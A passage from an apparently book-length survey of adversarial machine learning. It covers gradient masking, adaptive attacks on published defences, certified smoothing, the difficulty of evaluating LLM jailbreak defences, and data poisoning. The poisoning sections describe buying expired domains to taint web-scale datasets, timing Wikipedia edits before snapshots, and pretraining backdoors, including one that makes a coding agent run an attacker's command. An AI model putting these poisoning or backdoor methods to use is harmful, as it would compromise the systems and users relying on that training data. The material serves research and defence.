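In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues proposed adversarial training as a defence against their own attack. It generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network their correct labels. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) points out that the defended MNIST network made slightly more errors on examples transferred from another network than on examples made with its own gradient. The examples made with its own gradient should have been at least as effective, because an attacker who knows the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can do.

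### Hiding the gradient

The explanation is gradient masking, in which the gradient becomes useless to an attacker while the model's errors remain. The small neural networks in the 2013 PDF experiment had this kind of protection by accident, because their scores were almost flat. If the owner of the toy spam filter rounds every score to 0 or 1, a slight change to a message almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Adding "meeting" twice still gets the spam through, though. An attacker can get a usable gradient by training a surrogate without the rounding, and changes found with it also work on the rounded filter because the decision boundary has not moved.

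In their study of transfer on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues measured how far adversarial training moves a real network's decision boundary. Adversarially training the target increased the average distance between its boundary and an undefended network's only from 0.32 to 0.63. The length of the perturbation needed to cross both boundaries rose from 1.96 to 2.27, still far less than the attack's perturbation length of 5.

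### Training against a single step

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* explains how training can produce this result. It mainly examines an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and others had trained on ImageNet against a single-step attack, a variant of the fast gradient sign method that pushes each image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The network resisted single-step attacks. Multi-step attacks still fooled it but seldom transferred between models, so Kurakin and others concluded that it should withstand black-box attackers.

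Training of this kind minimises the loss on images altered by a single step. There are two ways to make that loss small. The network can become robust to every change within the budget, or its loss can become so sharply curved around each image that a single step lands somewhere harmless:

$$L\bigl(h(x_{\text{step}}),\,y\bigr) \;\ll\; \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\bigl(h(x'),\,y\bigr)$$

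Here $h$ is the network, $x_{\text{step}}$ is the image after the single step, and the right-hand side is the loss under the best possible attack. $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel. The second outcome is possible because the attack uses the gradient of the network being trained, so the same weights determine both the defence and the strength of the attack.

Tramèr and colleagues found that the second outcome had occurred. A single step produced 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack could reach on an ordinary Inception v3, but 7% on the adversarially trained network. The gradient was larger on average than before, rather than flat as in the PDF experiment, but it pointed in a poor direction. Images made with it were less effective even against undefended networks, which suggests that training had weakened the attack as well as adapting the network to it.

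An attacker can get past the sharp curvature by taking a small random step first:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\text{sign}(z), \qquad x^{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_{x'} J(x', y)\bigr)$$

where $z$ is random noise and $\alpha$ is the part of the budget spent on it. With half the budget spent this way, the error rate of the adversarially trained Inception v3 rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack that took two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so a random first step was more useful than one that followed the network's own gradient.

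### Borrowing examples from other models

The remedy was to generate some of the adversarial examples for training with other networks, whose weights stay fixed. For each batch, the procedure randomly picks either the network in training or one of the fixed networks, and uses the chosen network's gradient to alter half of the images. Adversarial examples transfer between networks, so those from a fixed network reasonably approximate a strong attack, and training cannot make them weaker.

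The table gives error rates on ImageNet, with a change of 16 out of 256 levels per pixel. The last column gives the highest error rate over 20 attacks made on networks that were not used in training.

| Network | Training | Unaltered images | Single step, own gradient | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
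| Inception v3 | ensemble, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | ensemble, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | ensemble, two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Adding a third fixed network barely helped against transferred attacks, and it made the trained network much easier to fool using its own gradient. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from separating the attack from the network being trained, and less from the variety of examples.

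Tramèr and colleagues also proved a bound on the errors that a future black-box attack can cause, provided it is not much stronger, on average, than the attacks used in training, but attackers need not meet that condition. In a 2017 competition at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, their Inception ResNet came first among 70 defences in the opening round, with 95.3% accuracy under attack on an easy set of images. They then published the network so that other entrants could attack it knowing all its weights. The winner of the final round also averaged 95.3%, but fell to 11.8% against some attacks. Another entry had the highest worst-case accuracy, at 53.6% across all submitted attacks. It added random changes to each image before passing it to the published network.

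Ensemble adversarial training did not protect against attackers who know the weights. Multi-step attacks and the random-step attack fooled the ensemble-trained networks about as often as they fooled the network with ordinary adversarial training. A month after the paper appeared, another group made the same objection and proposed training against a stronger attack.

### Training against the worst case

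That group was Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote adversarial training as a single problem with two levels:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Bigr]$$

The set $S$ contains every perturbation within the budget. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most for fixed weights $\theta$. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. Single-step training also fits the formula, but it solves the inner problem very crudely.

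Mądry and colleagues solve the inner problem with projected gradient descent (PGD). The Cagliari group had used much the same method in 2013, but Mądry and colleagues start each run from a random point within the budget. The network then trains on the altered images in the usual way. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the true inner maximum is also a correct direction for the outer problem. The theorem's assumptions do not strictly hold here, because deep networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but in practice the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

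If the loss is low for every perturbation in $S$, no attack within the budget can succeed. But PGD tries only some of those perturbations, so this guarantee doesn't cover a network that has only been shown to resist PGD. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that such a network will resist any attack that relies on gradients. In support, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found many separate maxima with very similar losses and no outliers. PGD is therefore unlikely to find a much higher maximum, although an isolated one could still exist.

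Network size mattered a great deal in PGD training. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task assigned every image to the same class when trained this way. A large CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on unaltered photographs, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Under a 20-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255, its accuracy was 45.8%, which Mądry and colleagues called "still far from satisfactory". Their MNIST network reached 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. However, Tramèr and colleagues showed that turning every MNIST pixel black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training, so success on MNIST is weak evidence of robustness on photographs.

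### Seven of nine, then thirteen of thirteen

By 2018 researchers were publishing many other defences and testing them with PGD or similar attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine that a leading conference, ICLR, had accepted that year and that claimed to withstand white-box attacks without offering a proof. Seven relied on a broken gradient. In most cases a component of the defence broke it, and the attackers found a way round each type:

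| What breaks the gradient | How the attacker gets round it |
|---|---|
| A component that cannot be differentiated, or that gives wrong gradients | Run the defence normally, but compute the gradient through a smooth substitute |
| Random changes to the image or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws, as in the attack on the 3D-printed turtle |
| A very long computation, in which the gradient vanishes or explodes | Rewrite the problem in variables that avoid differentiating through that computation |

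The first method is simple to apply to a defence that cleans up an image before classifying it. Because the cleaned image $g(x)$ looks much like $x$, the attacker includes the cleaning when computing the output but calculates the gradient as if the cleaning did nothing. Each step is slightly wrong, but enough steps still produce an adversarial example.

These attacks completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the last. Four ended with 0% accuracy under attack and two with 5% and 9%. These figures exclude the adversarial training that some of the seven had also included. The two defences that did not rely on broken gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the other kept 15% under a smaller budget. Athalye and colleagues left out ensemble adversarial training because it was claimed to be secure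 only against black-box attacks.

They also listed signs that a defence is masking its gradient:

- Single-step attacks do better than multi-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

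The adversarially trained Inception v3 showed the second sign. Its error rate was 26.6% under a single-step attack that used its own gradient and 36.3% on adversarial examples made with an undefended Inception v4.

Researchers responded with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence being tested. The share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then chose thirteen defences, each illustrating a different idea, from three leading conferences and broke them all. The attacks reduced most of the defences to the accuracy of an undefended baseline. The team contacted the developers of every defence, and all who replied acknowledged that the attacks worked.

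The tools needed for these attacks already existed. Many of the original papers had tested a new defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack. Others had optimised a loss that did not match the attacker's goal, so even a perfect optimiser might not have fooled the model. Several papers combined a new defence with adversarial training and reported an improvement, but the combination was often less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak. The new attacks were usually simpler than the ones in the original papers. No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that a person has to tailor the attack each time.

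The result means that when a defence passed its authors' own adaptive test, this was poor evidence that it worked. The thirteen defences were not a random sample, so the result doesn't prove that every defence of the period was worthless.

### A guarantee from random noise

A proof can escape this cycle, because no later attack can overturn it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to obtain one for any classifier $f$. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most frequent class:

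$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\bigl(f(x+\eta) = c\bigr), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise $\eta$ changes each pixel value independently, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the winning class gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up gets $p_B$, then no perturbation shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr)$$

can change the answer. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, suppose that $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the vote splits 90% to 10%. $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28, so $R$ is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

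To see why this works, picture the noisy copies as a cloud around the image. A perturbation $\delta$ slides the whole cloud sideways. If $\delta$ is short compared with the width of the cloud, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the votes cannot change much. With two classes, the worst case is a straight boundary at right angles to $\delta$, for which the winner's share falls to

$$\Phi\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\Bigr)$$

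This stays above one half as long as $\delta$ is shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is again 0.64 in the example. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

The certificate promises that the answer will not change, which is no help if the answer was wrong to begin with. It holds with very high probability rather than certainty, since the defender estimates the vote shares from a sample. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify, as the results on ImageNet illustrate:

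| Radius | Correct and certified at this radius | Correct with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small. A perturbation of length 1 could change 1,000 pixel values by 8 levels each, on a scale of 0 to 255. Tests on ImageNet commonly let the attacker change every value by 4 levels, which adds up to a length of about 6 on a 224 × 224 colour image. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people cannot see, and concludes that no defence yet combines provable guarantees, practical robustness and the ability to scale.

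### Robust accuracy by 2026

Adversarial training remains the standard defence for image classifiers. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models, with entries up to 2024, with ordinary models. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the comparison correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% under attack, when each pixel can change by up to 8 levels out of 255. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% against a different attack with the same limit.

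The table gives averages for each test. The last column is the loss of accuracy on unaltered images, compared with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

| Images and budget | Models | Accuracy with no attack | Robust accuracy | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
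| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

A chart caption gives 64% as the highest robust accuracy for ImageNet. That figure is doubtful, because the caption gives the same figure for CIFAR-10, where the text gives 75.28%. The ImageNet average of 46.7% is safer to rely on. Some of the losses in the last column are also approximate, because Bunzel had exact matches for only about half of the networks and used a related design for most of the others.

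Making a model larger does not by itself make it robust. *Dithering Defense* (2026) describes attacks on three sizes of an undefended vision network that was used to search for matching photographs. Changes of at most 3 levels per pixel reduced the network's search score to below 1.6% at every size.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far adversarial training could go with more computing power. They trained CIFAR-10 networks of many sizes on up to 100 million artificial images and fitted formulas to the results. With perfectly realistic training images, one formula for the loss simplifies to

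$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but $E$ remains. In terms of accuracy, this predicts a slow rise and then a plateau near 90%. Using the formulas to choose the size of network and dataset, the researchers set a record of 73.71%, about 3 points above the previous one. They estimated that matching human performance would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed. The estimate extrapolates a long way from the data and assumes current training methods, so a better method could change it.

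### Errors in the tests

The plateau reflected the test as much as the networks. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people and GPT-4 the 2,629 images that their best network got wrong under attack. The reviewers judged that 727 no longer fitted their labels. Some had become unrecognisable, and others clearly showed a different object. When an attack targets a robust network, a change of 8 levels per pixel can do this to a CIFAR-10 image, which is only 32 pixels wide.

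Crediting people with every image the network got right gives them an average score of about 90% on the full test, close to the predicted plateau. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human score to 96.46%. The leaderboard therefore overstates how far networks are from human performance, but a 17-point gap remains. All three people were members of the research team, so the exact figures need confirming in a larger study.

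Faulty attack software causes the opposite error, making models look more robust than they are. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks, all with the same limit on computation. They scored each attack by how close it came to the best result any attack achieved across a range of perturbation budgets. APGD, an improved version of PGD, was one of the best, but on CIFAR-10 it scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. The researchers attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Other attacks crashed under certain conditions. Someone testing a weak model with the second library's APGD could wrongly conclude that it was robust.

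*Auto-ART* (2026) describes software that automates part of the checking. Before running the main attacks, it looks for signs of gradient masking, including a large difference between white-box and black-box results. It then tests each model under several measures of distance. Such checks can catch known mistakes but cannot replace the tailored attacks that broke the thirteen defences. A leaderboard score is only an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy, since a better attack could lower the score.

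### Why language models are harder

Adversarial robustness was a precisely defined problem for image classifiers. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that language models have made the problem harder to define, solve and evaluate. Two of the four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, had taken part in the re-evaluations of image defences.

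Their main example is the jailbreak, an input that gets a language model to produce content its developer wants it to refuse. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier assigns the wrong class and the change to the image stays within the perturbation budget. "Harmful" content has no comparable definition, and a perturbation budget makes little sense for jailbreaks because the model should withhold such content whatever the input. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model, which would be pointless with an image classifier because anyone can ruin one that way.

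Without a defined set of permitted changes, the min-max formula has no $S$ and a certificate has no radius. Gradient attacks also work poorly on text, because words cannot change by tiny amounts. Rando and colleagues cite 2024 work in which human experts found better attacks than automated methods. A defender who cannot generate strong attacks automatically has to train mainly on known ones.

Evaluations of defences often rely on a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Some judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. A defence that filters answers much as the judge does can get a nearly perfect score and still miss whatever the judge misses. A model that refuses everything is safe but worthless, so researchers must also measure usefulness, which has no single test. Companies can also update their models without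 notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, independently reached similar conclusions. They add that one standard check for masking no longer works for language models. An unlimited attack on an image classifier should always succeed, so a failure points to a faulty test. Automated attacks on language models often fail even when the model has no special defence, so a failure reveals little. They recommend measuring each type of harm separately and working on models that anyone can inspect.

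Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views. One is that the new difficulty is a sign that researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real ones. That may well be true, but it doesn't contradict their argument, since a more realistic problem can also be harder to measure. They see value in demonstrating attacks on real systems, and ask researchers whose aim is scientific understanding to choose narrow, clearly defined problems.

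Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, whereas an image classifier must give the right answer for every input. Rando and colleagues reply that a model can reveal the same knowledge in many forms, including as answers to a series of harmless-looking questions. Some defences monitor the model's internal activity for warning signs, but similar methods for images failed against later attacks, and researchers have already bypassed some of the newer ones.

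Some researchers point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this is probably true of typical attacks, but say that resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved. However, if the tests are too poor to demonstrate progress, as they argue, then those tests are also poor evidence that there has been none. The paper's title therefore claims more than its case studies can establish.

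The remaining view is that developers do not need a robust model if they surround it with enough other safeguards to make failures rare. Rando and colleagues agree that such safeguards have protected users, but they worry that outsiders cannot properly test complicated and secret systems. They cite cases in which obstacles to security research led to serious breaches. Their objection applies more to secrecy than to layers of protection, which a developer could open to outside testers.

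## 2017 to 2026: backdoors and the poisoning of web-scale training data

Adversarial training and randomized smoothing protect a finished model against altered inputs, but not against an attacker who has tampered with its training data. The poisoning experiments up to 2012 used datasets small enough for a person to inspect. By 2017, many developers were paying other companies to train their networks or downloading trained ones. A few years later, they were training on billions of images and web pages that nobody had checked.

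### Three aims

A poisoner may want to make a model worse in general, to cause one particular mistake, or to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears.

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes and the 2012 attack on support vector machines were both meant to lower a model's overall accuracy. Neural networks are also vulnerable to such attacks. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) cites an experiment in which an attacker who could change 3% of the training data lowered accuracy by 11% despite strong defences. But an owner who tests the model will notice a loss of that size and may refuse to use it.

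In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed how a backdoor avoids this problem. They imagined a customer who pays an outside company to train a network and accepts the result only if it does well on test images the customer has kept back. A dishonest trainer copies some of the training images, adds a small mark and a false label to each copy, and trains the network on both the clean images and the marked copies. The network learns the ordinary task from the clean images, and it also learns to give the false label when the mark is present.

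In the first test, the mark was a single bright pixel in the corner of an MNIST digit. The researchers tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The backdoored networks' error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a normally trained network's, and they classified more than 99.9% of marked digits as the attacker chose. In a second test, a yellow square about the size of a sticky note made a traffic sign detector classify 90.3% of stop signs as speed limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a normally trained detector. When the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real sticky note on it, the detector labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose any mark, whereas the stickers that Eykholt and colleagues designed for stop signs had to exploit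 errors that a normally trained network already made.

Retraining on clean data did not reliably remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored detector for US signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs, as a customer might after downloading it. The new detector was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a detector without the backdoor. On marked signs it was 61.6% accurate, compared with 70.2% for the detector without the backdoor. Strengthening the neurons that responded to the mark lowered the backdoored detector's accuracy on marked signs to 45.1%, but also lowered its accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%.

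### Poison with correct labels

Anyone who looked through the BadNets training data would have found stop signs labelled as speed limits. Shafahi and colleagues removed this clue with clean-label poisoning, in which every poisoned image has the label a careful person would give it. They aimed to make the model misclassify one chosen target image, which the attacker never alters. This suits an attacker who cannot change the input at the time of use, for example because a guard watches people at a face recognition camera.

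Suppose the target $t$ is a photograph of a fish that the attacker wants the network to classify as a dog. The attacker starts from a photograph of a dog, $b$, and looks for the image

$$p = \arg\min_x\; \lVert f(x) - f(t)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x - b\rVert^2$$

Here $f$ gives the network's features, the output of its second-to-last layer. The first term pulls the image's features towards those of the fish. The second term keeps the image looking like the dog, and $\beta$ sets how strictly. A person correctly labels the result "dog". During training, the decision boundary moves to put this image on the dog side, and the fish, which has almost the same features, ends up there too.

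Shafahi and colleagues tested this on an Inception-v3 network whose last layer they retrained on 1,801 images of dogs and fish. Each of their 1,099 trials used a different target and one poisoned image, and all succeeded. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 points, from 99.5%. The setting favoured the attacker, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and could fit every training image exactly, including the poisoned one. When all the layers of a smaller network were retrained, the early layers learned to separate the poisoned image from the target, and a single image no longer moved the decision boundary. With about 50 poisoned images, the attack succeeded in up to 60% of cases.

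That attacker had to know the network's weights. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) demonstrated clean-label poison that worked on image classifiers the attacker could not inspect. *MetaPoison* (2020) used a workable approximation, for deep networks, of the two-level formulation that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had used in 2012, and reported the first clean-label attacks on networks trained from scratch.

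### Getting into the dataset

These experiments started with poison already in the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an outsider could put it there.

Large image datasets such as LAION-400M are often distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, because distributing the images would be expensive and legally risky. Each user must therefore download the images from the listed addresses. Some of the domains have expired since the list was made, and anyone who buys one can choose what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or of a similar dataset, COYO-700M. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, they bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded the requests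 without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They measured the possible harm on their own computers. After they replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, a model trained on the result misclassified a chosen image as intended in 60% of cases. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as obscene succeeded in over 90% of cases.

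Attackers need a different approach for Wikipedia, since volunteers soon undo most vandalism. But developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia produces twice a month by going through the articles in a predictable order. A false edit made just before the snapshot reaches an article stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past records, without editing anything, that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles. The figure for other languages ranged from about 1% to 25%. They acknowledge that Wikipedia would probably block anyone who made edits on that scale.

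They also looked for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison two of the image datasets. The only suspicious case was a domain reseller whose site returned an advertisement for every request.

### 250 documents

Language models first learn from text, mainly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then train them further to behave as assistants. Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so this assumption implies that they are harder to poison, because the attacker must supply more text.

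In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by fixing the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the text and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

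The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model, when it was trained on its standard amount of text, and 0.00016% for the largest, which saw over 20 times as much clean text.

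The pattern held for two other backdoors. One made a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. The other, planted during fine-tuning (the further training that follows pretraining), made assistants comply with harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. Raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

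The figure of 250 applies to the gibberish backdoor in models that had only been through pretraining. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns such a model into an assistant, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. In their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Gibberish is easy for a model to learn and for a user to notice, and they left open whether more complicated behaviour would need more documents.

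### A backdoor that runs commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a more dangerous backdoor through the whole training process. It was meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by typing commands on a user's computer, using three further stages of training on clean data: imitating good answers, learning which answers people prefer, and practising tasks that a program can check.

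Hu and colleagues used two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger was a string of unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The everyday trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", the name of the AI company where several of the researchers work. Such a path could appear in an employee's own request, without the attacker planting it. The researchers made up all the paths and tested the agents on ones that did not appear in the poisoned data.

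The table gives the share of requests for which the finished agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Weights | Everyday trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting a success when any of 32 attempts works makes the attack look more reliable than it is on a single request. If every request were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7% figure. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because an agent in real use would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

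Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. The poisoned agents never produced the malicious command on ordinary command-line tasks. The clean stages of training did not remove the backdoor either. For the largest model and the everyday trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

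The poison behind these results stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in documents that otherwise looked like ordinary technical writing. Hu and colleagues also tried imitation chat transcripts in which an assistant responded to the trigger. In the largest model, the attack then succeeded only 3.2% of the time with the everyday trigger and never with the rare one. The researchers suggest that training on clean conversations easily overwrites a pattern of response but does not correct a false claim the model has learned, though they did not test this directly.

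### Number or proportion

Souly's result suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters, rather than their share of the data. Hu's table shows that larger models retained more of what they learned from the poison. This doesn't add support for Souly's result, because all three models were trained on the same text with the same poison, so neither the number nor the share changed.

Hu and colleagues varied the amount of poison for the largest model and the rare trigger, with one run at each level. With 0.1% poison, the final success rate was 20.0% (the 10.5% in the table averages three runs). With 0.01% it was 0.8%, and with 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it was 1.4%. The last two figures are too close to rank. The number and proportion of poisoned documents fell together, so this experiment cannot separate their effects either, but it does show that 250 documents is not a universal threshold.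 The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly's 250 longer documents. That much text reliably planted Souly's gibberish backdoor, but Hu's more complex backdoor rarely worked after the later stages of training.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied proportion directly, though for general damage rather than backdoors. They trained language models with different shares $\varepsilon$ of poisoned text and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. It approximately followed

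$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where the exponent $a$ was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. This was unexpected. A trained model sits near the bottom of a valley in the loss. If a little poison shifts the weights by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the floor of the valley is smoothly curved, the loss should rise with the square of the shift. The exponent would then be 2, and halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter.

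To explain a different exponent, Halder and colleagues analysed a simplified learner whose data contains rare but very informative examples. The learner caps extreme values. A low cap throws away useful information, while a high one gives poison more influence, and the best compromise depends on how much poison there is. If the chance of a value larger than $u$ falls as $u^{-q}$, the damage under the best cap grows as

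$$\varepsilon^{\,q/(q+2)} \quad\text{or}\quad \varepsilon^{\,2-2/q}$$

The first formula applies when the learner has only a few examples of each feature, and the second when it has plenty. For $q = 2$ the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so reducing the share of poison by a factor of 100 cuts the damage by a factor of 10 if data is scarce and 100 if it is plentiful.

The difference arises because clean examples of a feature dilute poisoned ones, so a single poisoned example can dominate a feature that has few clean examples. This bears on the dispute about numbers because backdoor triggers are an extreme case. If a trigger string never occurs in clean text, there are no clean examples to dilute the poison, however much other text the model is trained on.

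The SpamBayes filter behaves the same way. To turn a word from honest mail, such as "invoice", into a sign of spam, an attacker must send ten times as many emails if there is ten times as much honest mail. A made-up word occurs in no legitimate mail, so a few spam messages containing it are enough to give it a high score, however large the mailbox is. On this reading, the proportion of poison matters only among the data that bears on the same point, and the rest of the dataset is irrelevant for a rare trigger. Halder and colleagues do not draw this conclusion about backdoors, and they describe the link between their simplified learner and real language models as an open question.

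Poison that competes with honest text should then be easier to dilute. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) allows a partial test. The researchers poisoned models of several sizes to prefer one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and trained each on about 40 tokens of text per weight. A model with 65 million weights and 0.01% poison was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and one with 709 million weights and 0.001% poison on about 284,000. The poison raised the preference for the favoured brand by 9.5 points in the first and 11.1 in the second, although its proportion differed by a factor of ten. This supports measuring poison by the number of documents rather than their proportion, even when it competes with honest text. A second pair, with 520,000 to 600,000 poisoned tokens each, fits less well. The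 effect was 16.0 points in a model with 150 million weights and 11.2 in one with 1.3 billion, where the poison was ten times as dilute. The models in each pair also differ in size, which could hide some of the effect of dilution.

### Keeping poison out

The most direct defence against the purchase of expired domains is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. Users can then discard any image that no longer matches. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets added such hashes. Checking them catches every substituted image but also rejects many harmless ones, because websites often resize or re-encode their images. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

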